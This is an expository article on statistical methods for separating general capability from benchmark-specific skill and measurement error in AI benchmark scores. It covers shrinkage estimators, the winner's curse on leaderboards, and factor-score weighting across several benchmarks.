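# Inferring Shared Capability from AI Benchmark Scores

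## What a benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, with a rule for marking the results, used to compare AI models. The score is most often the percentage of tasks a model solves. Suppose models released around the same time average 50 on a coding benchmark. A developer's previous model scored 50, and its new one scores 70. An outside observer wants to know how much better the new model is in general, including at work nobody has built a test for.

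An observer cannot answer that question from the 20 points alone, because the total may combine ability that helps with nearly every task, skill specific to this benchmark, and luck on the day of the test. Psychologists met the same problem with exam marks more than a century ago. Two families of methods deal with it: signal extraction, which estimates an unseen component from an observed sum, and factor models, which account for many scores by a few shared quantities. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the same thing as capabilities.

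Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks at a computer's command line, is a fair example of how a coding score is produced. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's leaderboard shows the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs of the full set. Each score is for a model paired with an agent tool, the software through which the model acts on the computer, because the choice of tool affects the result.

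### The statistical terms

Variance measures how much scores differ from model to model. It is the average squared distance between each model's score and the average score. The coding benchmark in the example has a variance of 100 squared points. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is 10 points and is easier to picture.

Standardising a score means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The new model's 70 becomes (70 − 50) / 10 = 2, or two standard deviations above the average, which we can compare with a standardised score from a test with a different scale. Correlation is the average product of two standardised scores. It ranges from −1 to 1. At −1, one score falls in exact proportion as the other rises, at 0 the two have no straight-line relation, and at 1 they rise in exact proportion.

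The Gaussian distribution is the bell curve. Its average and variance determine it completely. About 68% of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% lie within two. If scores on the coding benchmark follow this distribution, roughly two thirds of models score between 40 and 60, and about one in forty scores 70 or higher.

### The component model

The whole analysis starts from one equation:

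score = benchmark average + loading × *g* + task-specific component + measurement error

or, for model *i* on benchmark *j*,

*x*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *s*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g* is the shared capability factor, the component that raises or lowers a model's scores on many benchmarks together. The loading *λ* is how many points a benchmark's score changes when *g* rises by one unit. The task-specific component *s* is the lasting part of a model's score on one benchmark that *g* does not explain, such as skill in the programming language most of its tasks use. Measurement error *e* is the part of the score that would change if someone tested the same model again.

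The equation treats *g*, *s* and *e* as uncorrelated. A model with high *g* is no likelier than another to have a flair for this particular benchmark, or a lucky run on it. The benefit of that assumption is that variances then simply add:

Var(*x*) = *λ*² Var(*g*) + Var(*s*) + Var(*e*)

One numerical case, invented for illustration, will serve throughout. It concerns models released at about the same time.

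| Component | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared capability (*g*) | 25 | 5 |
| Task-specific skill (*s*) | 64 | 8 |
| Measurement error (*e*) | 11 | 3.3 |
| Total | 100 | 10 |

The common share, the fraction of the variance due to *g*, is 25%. The other 75 squared points are the benchmark's unique variance, which combines task-specific skill and measurement error. Since *g* has no natural unit, this case uses a loading of 1, so one unit of *g* corresponds to one point on this benchmark. Giving *g* a variance of 1 and the benchmark a loading of 5 would describe the same situation.

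Analyses of real leaderboards use much the same decomposition. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and described performance as approximately the sum of a general factor, a benchmark-specific part and item noise. Kearns gives the textbook form, *x* = *Lf* + *e*, in which *f* holds the shared factors, *L* their loadings and *e* everything left over. Here *e* combines task-specific skill with measurement error, but repeating the test separates them.

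### What repeating the test removes

When a model is retested, its measurement error changes but its task-specific skill does not. Averaging over *n* independent retests divides the error variance by *n*, so four retests reduce it from 11 to 2.75. Unlimited retesting would reduce the total variance only from 100 to 89. *g* would still contribute 25, so the common share would rise only from 25% to 28%.

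That arithmetic works only if the retests are independent, and rerunning the same questions doesn't make them so. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark's questions are only one of many equally good samples. The two variances add up to the total, and rerunning a fixed set of questions averages away only the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, drawing a new set of questions would typically shift a score by about 5 points, so a 2-point lead is little evidence that the second model is better.

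How much reruns help depends on whether prediction noise or data noise is larger. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, and found that data noise was only about a sixth the size of prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total error in that comparison by roughly three-quarters. The 3.3-point error in the running case is about what a single pass through 230 right-or-wrong questions gives for a model that solves half of them.

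The test set-up also adds error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computers running a test can move agentic coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Rerunning a test under the same unsuitable memory limit repeats the error, so testers have to vary the set-up or correct it. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench corrected theirs for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose time, processor and memory limits that did not affect the results. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

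*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", according to the news site ExecutiveGov. In the notation used here, generalized accuracy corresponds to *μ* + *λg* + *s*. It is free of measurement error, but it still mixes general ability with skill at this one sort of task.

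The same goes for the 20-point gain. Each of the developer's two scores has an error variance of 11, so the difference between them has an error variance of 22 and a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The gain is more than four times that, so it is statistically significant, and the new model is almost certainly better at this benchmark. But the observer asked about general ability, and a gain on one benchmark, however significant, is not enough to show that general ability has improved.

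### Why one total cannot reveal its parts

The new model's score of 70 is 20 points above the average of 50, so *g* + *s* + *e* = 20. This single equation isn't enough to determine three unknowns. *g* could be 20 and the other two zero, or *g* could be 0, with *s* at 17 and *e* at 3. The model could even be somewhat worse than average in general, with *g* at −4, *s* at 22 and *e* at 2.

Given the variances, some of these splits are far more plausible than others. A value of 20 would be four standard deviations from the mean for *g* alone, two and a half for *s* alone, and six for *e* alone. Task-specific skill is therefore the most likely source of most of the gain, and pure luck in testing is close to impossible. Signal extraction turns this comparison into an estimate. If the variances of *g* and *s* were swapped, *g* would be the most likely source of most of the gain for the same score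 of 70. You couldn't detect the swap from the spread of scores on the benchmark, because the total variance is 100 either way.

Estimating the variances therefore requires data beyond the single set of scores. Suppose someone retests all the models with fresh questions of the same kind. The two sets of scores share *g* and *s* but not *e*, so they correlate at 0.89. Now suppose someone tests the models on a different benchmark with the same three variances and the same loading. Scores on the two benchmarks share only *g*, so they correlate at 0.25. The difference between the two correlations, 0.64, is the task-specific share of the variance.

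A composite score is a single number made by averaging or weighting scores on several benchmarks. In the well-known Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI puts results from many benchmarks on a single "general capability" scale, with an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that links the index to the expected score. Anyone with the underlying table of results can separate a composite into its benchmark scores, but no table lists the unobserved components *g*, *s* and *e* that add up to each of those scores. Hardy and colleagues show formally that if scores contain both a general factor and benchmark-specific ones, two models can match on every benchmark in the table and still have different mixes of general and specific ability.

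### Spearman's observation

The idea of a shared component goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared schoolboys' ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two close tones apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively, from 0.40 for tone discrimination and music to 0.83 for classics and French.

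The correlations in each row of Spearman's table also ran from high to low in very nearly the same order. This is the pattern to expect if one factor alone connects the tests, because the correlation between any two tests would then equal the product of each one's correlation with the factor, and a test closely tied to the factor would correlate more strongly with all the others. Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", while the remaining, specific element seemed to be different in every branch.

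Spearman then estimated the ratio of common to specific influence for each activity, after removing measurement error. The ratio was 99 to 1 for classics, 49 to 51 for music, and 19 to 81 for telling apart small differences in weight. For the coding benchmark in the running case, 25 against 64 gives a ratio of about 28 to 72, closer to weight discrimination than to music. Spearman distinguished this ratio from the accuracy of the measurement. Common sense depended on the general factor more than mathematics did (96 against 74), but a subjective impression of a child's brightness was so imprecise that the child's place in the arithmetic class was a better guide in practice.

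The evidence was thin by modern standards. The main correlation in the school series rested on 22 pupils, and Spearman's corrections for measurement error sometimes gave correlations slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. He also found that his rule had a limit, because two Latin exercises shared something beyond the general factor that two French exercises lacked. A pair of coding benchmarks presumably shares something beyond the general factor too, and the assumption that task-specific parts are unrelated is weakest for such pairs.

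AI benchmarks also correlate positively. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 of them, much higher than the 0.25 in the running case. The two figures come from different kinds of comparison, though. As Epoch AI notes, models separated by years differ on almost any task, which raises correlations when a sample spans a long period, whereas the running case compares contemporaries.

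Positive correlations do not show what causes them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. The post offers a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general dimension, the next-largest pattern in the data separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, with Claude relatively strong on agentic tasks and weaker on vision and advanced mathematics. That pattern is only borderline significant and does not settle the question. It is safer to treat *g* as a statistical summary of correlated scores, which may or may not have a single cause.

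### Three assumptions

Besides the uncorrelated parts, the estimates built on this equation lean on three conditions that real benchmark data may not meet.

**Gaussian parts.** Hardy and colleagues, like most users of factor models, give the factors and the leftover terms Gaussian distributions. But percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. If the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, these limits are too far away to matter. On a benchmark where the average model scores 93, the limit at 100 would compress the upper end of the distribution.

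**Stable variances.** The figures 25, 64 and 11 describe one group of models at one time. Kearns points out that the population of language models is far more volatile than a human population, which makes it hard to find factors that stay the same across samples. An observer who applies variances from last year's models to this year's assumes that the mix has not changed.

The equation describes models whose results would have been published whether they were good or bad. Kearns warns of survivorship bias, since companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing. If a developer tests five equally able versions and publishes the best result, the measurement error in that result no longer averages zero, because a version is more likely to be selected when the error raises its score.

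## Estimating shared capability from one score

The new model scored 70 on a benchmark where its contemporaries average 50. An observer who knows the variances of *g*, task-specific skill and measurement error can work out a best guess at *g*:

estimate = group average + *β* × (score − group average)

When the loading is 1, the weight *β* is the variance of *g* divided by the total variance. In the running case, *β* is 25/100, or 0.25, so the estimate for a model that scored 70 is 50 + 0.25 × 20 = 55. The best guess at the model's *g* is therefore 5 points above average, and a model with that *g* and average task-specific skill would score about 55. Moving the estimate from 70 toward the group average of 50 is called shrinkage. The less informative the score, the closer the estimate is to the group average.

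### Deriving the weight

Call the score minus the group average the surprise, and suppose the observer estimates *g* as some weight *b* times the surprise. The estimate will be wrong by a different amount for each model. Squaring the errors and averaging them over the group gives

average squared error = Var(*g*) − 2*b* Cov(*g*, *x*) + *b*² Var(*x*)

The covariance, Cov(*g*, *x*), is the average product of the two quantities' distances from their averages. Since *g* is uncorrelated with task-specific skill and with measurement error, the only part of the score that moves with *g* is *g* itself, and the covariance equals Var(*g*), which is 25. Putting in the numbers gives

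average squared error = 25 − 50*b* + 100*b*² = 18.75 + 100(*b* − 0.25)²

The last term can't be negative, so the error is smallest when *b* is 0.25. The remaining error has a variance of 18.75, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Adding a constant to the estimate would increase the error by the constant's square, so a model with an average score gets an average estimate. For a loading *λ* other than 1, the weight is *λ*Var(*g*)/Var(*x*). With a loading of 5 and a *g* variance of 1, a 20-point surprise gives an estimated *g* of 1, which corresponds to the same 5 points on this benchmark.

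That calculation used only the variances and the lack of correlation, so 0.25 is the best weight for a straight-line rule whatever the shape of the distributions. A curved rule might still do better. For example, if most models had little task-specific skill and a few had a great deal, the best estimate would shrink very high scores more than ordinary ones.

If the components are independent and Gaussian, no curved rule can improve on the straight line. For a model with a given *g* to score 70, the other two components have to supply the remaining 20 − *g* points. The relative frequency of each value of *g* in the group is exp(−*g*²/50), and the relative frequency of the necessary remainder, which has a variance of 75, is exp(−(20 − *g*)²/150). Multiplying them gives

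exp(−*g*²/50) × exp(−(20 − *g*)²/150) = constant × exp(−(*g* − 5)²/37.5)

Among models that score 70, *g* follows another bell curve, with its centre at 5 and a variance of 18.75. The centre is the conditional mean, the average *g* of these models, and no other estimate has a smaller average squared error. There is a 95% chance that the new model's *g* lies between about −3.5 and 13.5, and about a 12% chance that its shared capability is below average.

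*The Regression Effect*, a teaching page from Duke University's statistics department, explains the intuition. A very high score could come from someone with even higher ability who had bad luck, or from someone with lower ability who had good luck. The second is more likely because more people are near the average than far above it. In the running example, a *g* of 5 with 15 points from other sources is about 14 times as likely as a *g* of 15 with 5 points from other sources.

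### Taking the whole surprise as general progress

An observer who credits all 20 points to general ability is using a weight of 1. The average squared error is then 75, or a typical error of 8.7 points. In the running case, this is worse than ignoring the benchmark and assuming every model is average, which gives an average squared error of 25, or a typical error of 5 points.

The mistake leads this observer to forecast 70 on a second benchmark with the same average, variances and loading, when the best forecast is 55. If the model then scores around 55, the observer may suspect that the developer trained it for the first test, but here scores drop by 15 points on average even without such training. The same mistake makes the observer underestimate models with low scores. A model that scored 30 is probably only about 5 points below average in general capability.

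The developer's claim to have improved on its own previous model is even less certain. The previous model scored 50, so its estimated *g* is zero and the estimated general gain is 5 points. If the two models' components are unrelated, the gain has a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and there is about a one-in-five chance that the new model is no better in general. Successive models from one developer probably have some skills in common, which would change both figures.

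### Kelley's true score

The psychologist Truman Kelley gave the same formula for school tests. For Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, a pupil's true score is the average that the pupil would get over an unlimited number of similar forms of the test. He estimated it as

estimated true score = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average

Here *r* is the test's reliability, the correlation between scores on two similar forms. In Kelley's example, 36 sixth-grade pupils took two forms of a reading test, and their scores correlated at 0.75. A pupil who scored 90 in a grade that averaged 66 therefore had an estimated true score of 84. Kelley measured uncertainty by the "probable error", the size that half of all errors exceed. Shrinking the score toward the grade average reduced the probable error from 5.4 points to 4.6. He thought the extra arithmetic was hardly worthwhile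 for a very reliable test, but essential for judging an individual on an unreliable one.

The form of Kelley's rule carries over to AI benchmarks, but Kelley was estimating a true score, which is free of measurement error and still includes skill at the particular test. In the running case, two forms of the coding benchmark correlate at 0.89, so Kelley's rule reduces the 20-point surprise to an estimate of 17.8 points for *g* and task-specific skill together. The share of *g* in that estimate is 25/89, or 5 points. This second step accounts for 12.8 of the 15 points of shrinkage, and an observer who used the benchmark's reliability as *β* would miss it.

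Shrunken estimates have smaller errors, but they are biased for individuals, as Brennan (2012) explained for Kelley's formula in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*. For example, models whose true *g* is 10 average 60 on the benchmark, so their average estimate is only 2.5. For these models, the raw surprise would be right on average.

However, the observer knows only which models scored 70, not which have a *g* of 10. Among the models that scored 70, the average *g* is 5, so the shrunken estimate is right on average and the raw surprise is 15 points too high. The objection is stronger if the goal is to treat each model fairly, because the rule systematically underestimates models that really are exceptional.

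### Lucas's producer

Economists encountered this problem with prices. Lucas (1973) described producers who each see the price in their own market but not the general price level, in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs*. If a baker can charge more for bread, it pays to bake more if bread has become more valuable relative to other goods, but not if all prices have risen.

In Lucas's model, the observed price (in logarithms) is the general price level plus a deviation peculiar to that market. The general level has variance *σ*² around what producers expected, and the deviation has variance *τ*². The producer's best estimate is

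estimated general level = (1 − *θ*) × observed price + *θ* × expected general level

where *θ* = *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²). This is Kelley's formula with 1 − *θ* in place of the reliability. If the market's own deviation accounts for three quarters of the variance, as everything except *g* does in the running case, a baker who sees a price 4% higher than expected puts 1% down to inflation and 3% to bread. The baker acts on the 3%, the specific part, whereas the observer of AI models wants the general part. The division is the same.

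Lucas's main point was that the weight depends on the environment. Where inflation is erratic, producers should attribute almost any price rise to it and barely change their output. He compared 18 countries using data from 1951 to 1967. An extra 1% of growth in total spending went with about 0.9% more output in the same year in the United States, where prices were stable, and about 0.01% more in Argentina, where they were volatile. But only Argentina and Paraguay had volatile prices, and Lucas conceded that the sample might amount to just two points. Economists have also disputed his explanation, though the formula does not depend on it.

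A benchmark's *β* can change even if the test stays the same. If developers moved from improving models across the board to specialising them, the same 20-point surprise would imply less general ability. Lucas's producers also measure the surprise relative to the price level they expected, given everything that had happened up to then. An observer of AI should likewise compare a new model with what they would expect of models released now, which takes more work when capability changes over time. Lucas assumed that producers know the variances, but observers of AI have to estimate them.

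### Why the leader's score misleads

Suppose 20 models like those in the running case take the benchmark, and all their scores are honest and published. The highest of 20 independent draws from a Gaussian distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model's expected lead over the group mean is about 18.7 points. About 4.7 points of that lead come from *g*, about 12 from task-specific skill and about 2 from measurement error.

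The leader is often not the most generally capable model. The highest *g* among the 20 averages 9.3 points, twice the leader's average, and in about 15% of such groups the leader's *g* would be below average. Adding models raises the top score much more than it raises the leader's *g*. With 100 models, the leader's average margin over the group rises to 25.1 points, of which 6.3 is *g*.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures one part of this effect on real leaderboards, which it calls the winner's curse. The term comes from auction theory, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The method draws random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranks the models again on each subset, and records how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds the same model's score on the full set. The average excess, rescaled to account for the smaller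 number of tasks, estimates how much luck has inflated the top score.

On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries in Xu and colleagues' data, two models tied for first with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. That 0.9-point change is small relative to the scores, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. When the researchers chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

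Xu and colleagues correct for luck in the choice of questions. In the running example, even a perfect correction for all measurement error would take only about 2 points off the leader's 18.7 and leave the 12 points of task-specific skill. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected score's relevance to practical use depends on how representative the benchmark is.

An observer who shrinks every score with the right *β* doesn't need to correct further for rank. If the models are independent, those that score 70 have an average *g* of 5, whether or not 70 is the top score. This may not hold if some results are withheld.

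### Where the weight comes from

In the running case, *β* equals the correlation between two different benchmarks, 0.25, because the benchmarks have equal common shares and nothing in common except *g*. If the common shares are unequal, the observer needs at least three benchmarks.

The estimate of *β* depends on the choice of the second benchmark. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. An observer who estimated *β* from two coding tests would therefore probably count some coding skill as general.

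Even a correlation of 0.68 would reduce the 20-point surprise to an estimate of 13.6 points, and the long span of release dates in the data raises that correlation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports correlations among four benchmarks separately for models from different periods. The average was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 for those released from September 2024 onward. With these averages as *β*, a 20-point surprise would give an estimate of 18 points of *g* for the earlier period and 8.6 for the later one. The later average is weak evidence that *β* has fallen, because limiting the data to models released around the same time left only four.

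A wider comparison group can raise the estimate. Suppose the running case also includes an equal number of older models, with an average score of 30 instead of 50, and the whole difference is due to *g*. The variance of *g* in the combined group rises from 25 to 125 and the total variance from 100 to 200, so *β* rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The average falls to 40, so the new model's score of 70 is now 30 points above average. The estimate on the benchmark's scale is 40 + 0.625 × 30 = 58.75, compared with 55 before.

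Both estimates are correct for their groups. Brennan lists it as a drawback of Kelley's formula that a person has one estimate for each group they belong to. Here the narrower group, contemporaries, is better because it accounts for the model's release date. The remaining standard deviation is 4.3 points, compared with 6.8 for the combined group. It would be a mistake to take *β* from the combined group and the average from contemporaries, which would put *g* at 12.5 points above average instead of 5.

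### What a wrong weight costs

In the running example, the formula gives the average squared error for any weight. The typical error in this table is the square root of that average.

| Weight used | Estimated *g* for a score of 70 | Typical error over all models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.68 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
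| 1 | 20 | 8.7 |

A weight anywhere between 0.10 and 0.40 raises the typical error by no more than about 6%. At 0.50, twice the correct weight, the observer's estimate is no more accurate than if they ignored the score, and at higher weights it is less accurate. The table averages over all models, however, and most of them score close to 50, where the weight hardly matters. The error added by a wrong weight grows in proportion to the surprise, so it is largest for the record scores that attract attention.

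Even a wrong weight keeps the models in the order of their scores, as long as it is positive and the observer shrinks every score toward the same average. The observer therefore needs an exact *β* only to estimate how much better one model is than another, not to choose the model most likely to be best from one benchmark.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of AI models has fallen for a given level of capability. Its capability estimates came from benchmark scores and so contained error. Across three ways of treating that error and two sets of reference benchmarks, the estimated price decline ranged from about 29% to about 59% a year. Zhu also tested the effect of removing six reference benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but under two of the three treatments the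 estimated price decline became much slower, because the gaps between the models' capability estimates had shrunk.

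## Combining several benchmark scores

After one score of 70, the new model's *g* could plausibly lie anywhere in a range of about 17 points, and calculating that range requires variances that can't be estimated from a single benchmark. Scores on other benchmarks help with both problems. The correlations between benchmarks show how strongly each one depends on *g*, so the observer can weight the scores to get a better estimate than any one of them gives.

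The arithmetic is simplest if the scores are standardised and *g* has a variance of 1. A benchmark's loading *λ* is then its correlation with *g*, its common share is *λ*², and its unique variance *ψ* is 1 − *λ*². The coding benchmark in the running case has a common share of 25%, so its loading is now 0.5, and one unit of *g* corresponds to 5 points on the benchmark.

### Loadings from correlations

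Each benchmark's unique part is unrelated to *g* and to the unique parts of the others. If we multiply two benchmarks' scores and average over all the models, only the part that comes from *g* remains:

*r*₁₂ = *λ*₁*λ*₂

One correlation is not enough to determine two loadings, because a correlation of 0.30 could come from loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 or of 0.3 and 1. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, describe the same problem in psychology. A researcher records whether patients show fear and whether they show loathing, and wants to infer an unobserved depression underlying both. The data contain three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns, and adding patients doesn't help.

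With a third benchmark there are three correlations and three loadings. Multiplying two of the correlations and dividing by the third cancels everything except the first loading:

*λ*₁² = *r*₁₂ × *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃

Suppose a mathematics benchmark (1), a coding benchmark (2) and a vision benchmark (3) have correlations *r*₁₂ = 0.30, *r*₁₃ = 0.24 and *r*₂₃ = 0.20. The squared loading for mathematics is 0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36, so the loading is 0.6. The loading for coding is then 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the loading for vision is 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4.

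| Benchmark | Loading | Common share | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Coding | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Vision | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Most of the variance in every benchmark is unique, yet the method still recovers the loadings, because unique variance doesn't contribute to the correlations.

In practice, the observer has only a sample of models. With 50 models, a measured correlation near 0.20 is typically off by about 0.14. If the measured correlation between coding and vision were 0.34 instead of 0.20, the estimated common share of the mathematics benchmark would fall from 36% to 21%. If it were 0.06, the estimate would be 120%, which is impossible.

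With only three benchmarks, we also can't test the assumption that *g* is all they share, because the formula gives an answer whether or not it is true. With four, we can test it, because there are six correlations and only four loadings. If *g* is all the benchmarks share, then *r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄, *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ and *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃ must be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings.

### The best weights

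Dividing a standardised score by its loading gives an estimate of *g* from that benchmark alone. The estimate equals *g* plus the unique part divided by *λ*, so its error variance is *ψ*/*λ*², which is 1.78 for mathematics, 3 for coding and 5.25 for vision.

When several estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate way to average them is to weight each one in inverse proportion to its error variance. Each estimate here is a score divided by *λ*, so its weight is proportional to *λ*²/*ψ*. The weight on the score itself is then proportional to *λ*/*ψ*, which is 0.94 for mathematics, 0.67 for coding and 0.48 for vision.

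To turn this into an estimate of *g*, divide by the sum of the three values of *λ*²/*ψ*, which is 1.086:

Bartlett score = 0.86 × mathematics + 0.61 × coding + 0.44 × vision

Statisticians name this score after Maurice Bartlett. Its error variance is 1/1.086, or 0.92, and adding the variance of *g* gives a total of 1.92. The shrinkage rule for a single score now applies to the combination, with *β* = 1/1.92 = 0.52:

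regression score = 0.45 × mathematics + 0.32 × coding + 0.23 × vision

The 0.52 is also the combination's reliability, defined here as the fraction of its variance due to *g* alone, unlike Kelley's reliability. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (Song and Hong, 2026) gives the general formula, *S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of *λ*²/*ψ* over all the benchmarks. The best single benchmark, mathematics, has a reliability of 0.36.

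The new model's coding score of 70 alone gives an estimated *g* 5 points above average. If the model is average at mathematics and vision, the estimate falls to 3.2 points. If it is two standard deviations above average on all three, the estimate rises to 10 points. The typical error is 3.5 points in both cases, down from 4.3 with the coding score alone.

### Scores that shrink and scores that do not

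The regression score is 0.52 times the Bartlett score, so both rank the models in the same order. Models whose true *g* is 2 have an average Bartlett score of 2 and an average regression score of 1.04. The Bartlett score is unbiased for an individual model, but its typical error over all models is 4.8 points on the coding scale, compared with 3.5 for the regression score. Assuming that every model is average gives a typical error of 5.0 points, hardly worse than the Bartlett score's.

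The regression score gives the best guess about one model. Bartlett scores are better for a published table whose readers have different comparison groups in mind, because each reader can shrink the scores toward the average of their own comparison group. Regression scores have already been shrunk, and a reader who doesn't notice may shrink them again.

If a factor model has several factors, regression and Bartlett scores can also produce different rankings. In the simulations in *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* (2016), regression scores were the most reliable in every condition, and Bartlett scores at best equalled them.

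Regression scores vary less than *g* does, and Bartlett scores vary more. About 2.3% of models have a *g* more than two standard deviations above average, but only 0.3% of regression scores and as many as 7.5% of Bartlett scores are above 2. Plausible values, which are random draws from the distribution of *g* given each model's benchmark scores, give the right percentage on average.

The same problem affects studies of the effects of capability. Suppose some harm rises with the square of *g*. Song and Hong show that any weighted sum of the scores with reliability *ρ* captures only *ρ*² of the variation in such a curve, or 27% for the three benchmarks, and that switching from regression to Bartlett scores makes no difference. In their simulations, neural networks trained on plausible values recovered the shape of curved relationships much better than networks trained on factor scores. When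 reliability was low, the plausible-value networks closed about four fifths of the gap to networks that had the true values. As the theory implies, they were no better at predicting the outcome from the observed scores, because a factor score already contains all the information the tests provide about the factor.

### Why averaging works

A plain average of the three standardised scores has a reliability of 0.50, compared with 0.52 for the best weights. That small loss may be worth accepting, because the best weights depend on loadings that the observer has to estimate. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, point out that estimated loadings, and therefore scoring weights, vary from sample to sample. For example, the observer whose sample gave a correlation of 0.34 between coding and vision would give coding nearly twice the weight of mathematics. That combination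 has a reliability of 0.47, which is lower than that of the plain average.

Averaging works because every benchmark contains the same *g* but a different unique part. In the running case, *g* contributes 25 squared points to the average however many benchmarks there are, while the contribution of the unique parts falls from 75 to 75/*k*. The common share of the average is therefore

25 / (25 + 75/*k*) = *k* / (*k* + 3)

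This is 0.40 with two benchmarks, 0.57 with four, and 0.80 with 12. Even the value for two is higher than the 0.28 that unlimited retesting of a single benchmark could reach. A model that averages 20 points above its contemporaries on 12 such benchmarks has an estimated *g* of 16 points, compared with 5 for a model with the same lead on one.

The number of benchmarks needed depends on the accuracy required. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) recommends that a factor score share at least 50% of its variance with the factor, and preferably 80% or 90%. If each benchmark has a common share of 0.25, reaching 50%, 80% and 90% takes 3, 12 and 27 benchmarks, respectively. In *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, the psychologist David Ward gives a general rule of at least six to eight items per scale, which would give the combined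 score here a common share of 0.67 to 0.73. A plain average also requires a score for every model on every benchmark, which public tables rarely have.

### When task-specific skills cluster

The formula *k*/(*k* + 3) assumes that the benchmarks have nothing in common except *g*. But scores on several coding benchmarks probably all depend on coding skill as well as *g*, and averaging the scores doesn't remove that skill's effect.

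Suppose the 100 squared points of variance in each benchmark consist of 25 from *g*, 25 from a skill shared with other benchmarks in the same cluster, and 50 unique to that benchmark. If 12 benchmarks fall into three equal clusters, the variance of their average is

25 + 25/3 + 50/12 = 37.5

The common share is 25/37.5, or 0.67, compared with 0.80 for 12 benchmarks without clusters. Adding more benchmarks to the same three clusters shrinks the last term toward zero but leaves the middle one unchanged, so the common share can't exceed 25/33.3, or 0.75.

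| Number of clusters | Common share with 12 benchmarks | Limit with unlimited benchmarks in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Twelve benchmarks spread over six clusters are as informative about *g* as an unlimited number in three clusters. An evaluator who wants to measure general capability should therefore add a new kind of benchmark rather than another coding test.

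The choice of weights matters more when clusters are uneven. Suppose ten of the 12 benchmarks test coding, one tests mathematics and one tests vision. The plain average has a common share of 0.53. Averaging within each cluster and then weighting the three clusters equally raises it to 0.56. The best weights for coding, mathematics and vision are in the ratio 5 to 2 to 2, and give 0.60. Coding gets the largest weight because ten tests measure it more precisely than one would, but its weight is five ninths, compared with ten twelfths in the plain average.

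Clusters also distort the estimated loadings. In this example, two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.50 with each other, and each correlates at 0.25 with a vision benchmark. All three have a true common share of 25%. The three-benchmark formula estimates this share at 50% for each coding benchmark and 12.5% for vision, because it treats the coding skill as *g*. The resulting weight on each coding benchmark is 3.5 times the weight on vision, although the correct weight on vision is a third larger than the weight on each coding benchmark.

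Consistent scores do not prove that benchmarks measure a general capability. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from the average correlation among tests. Twelve benchmarks in three equal clusters can have an alpha of 0.85 even though the general factor, *g*, accounts for only 67% of the variance in their average.

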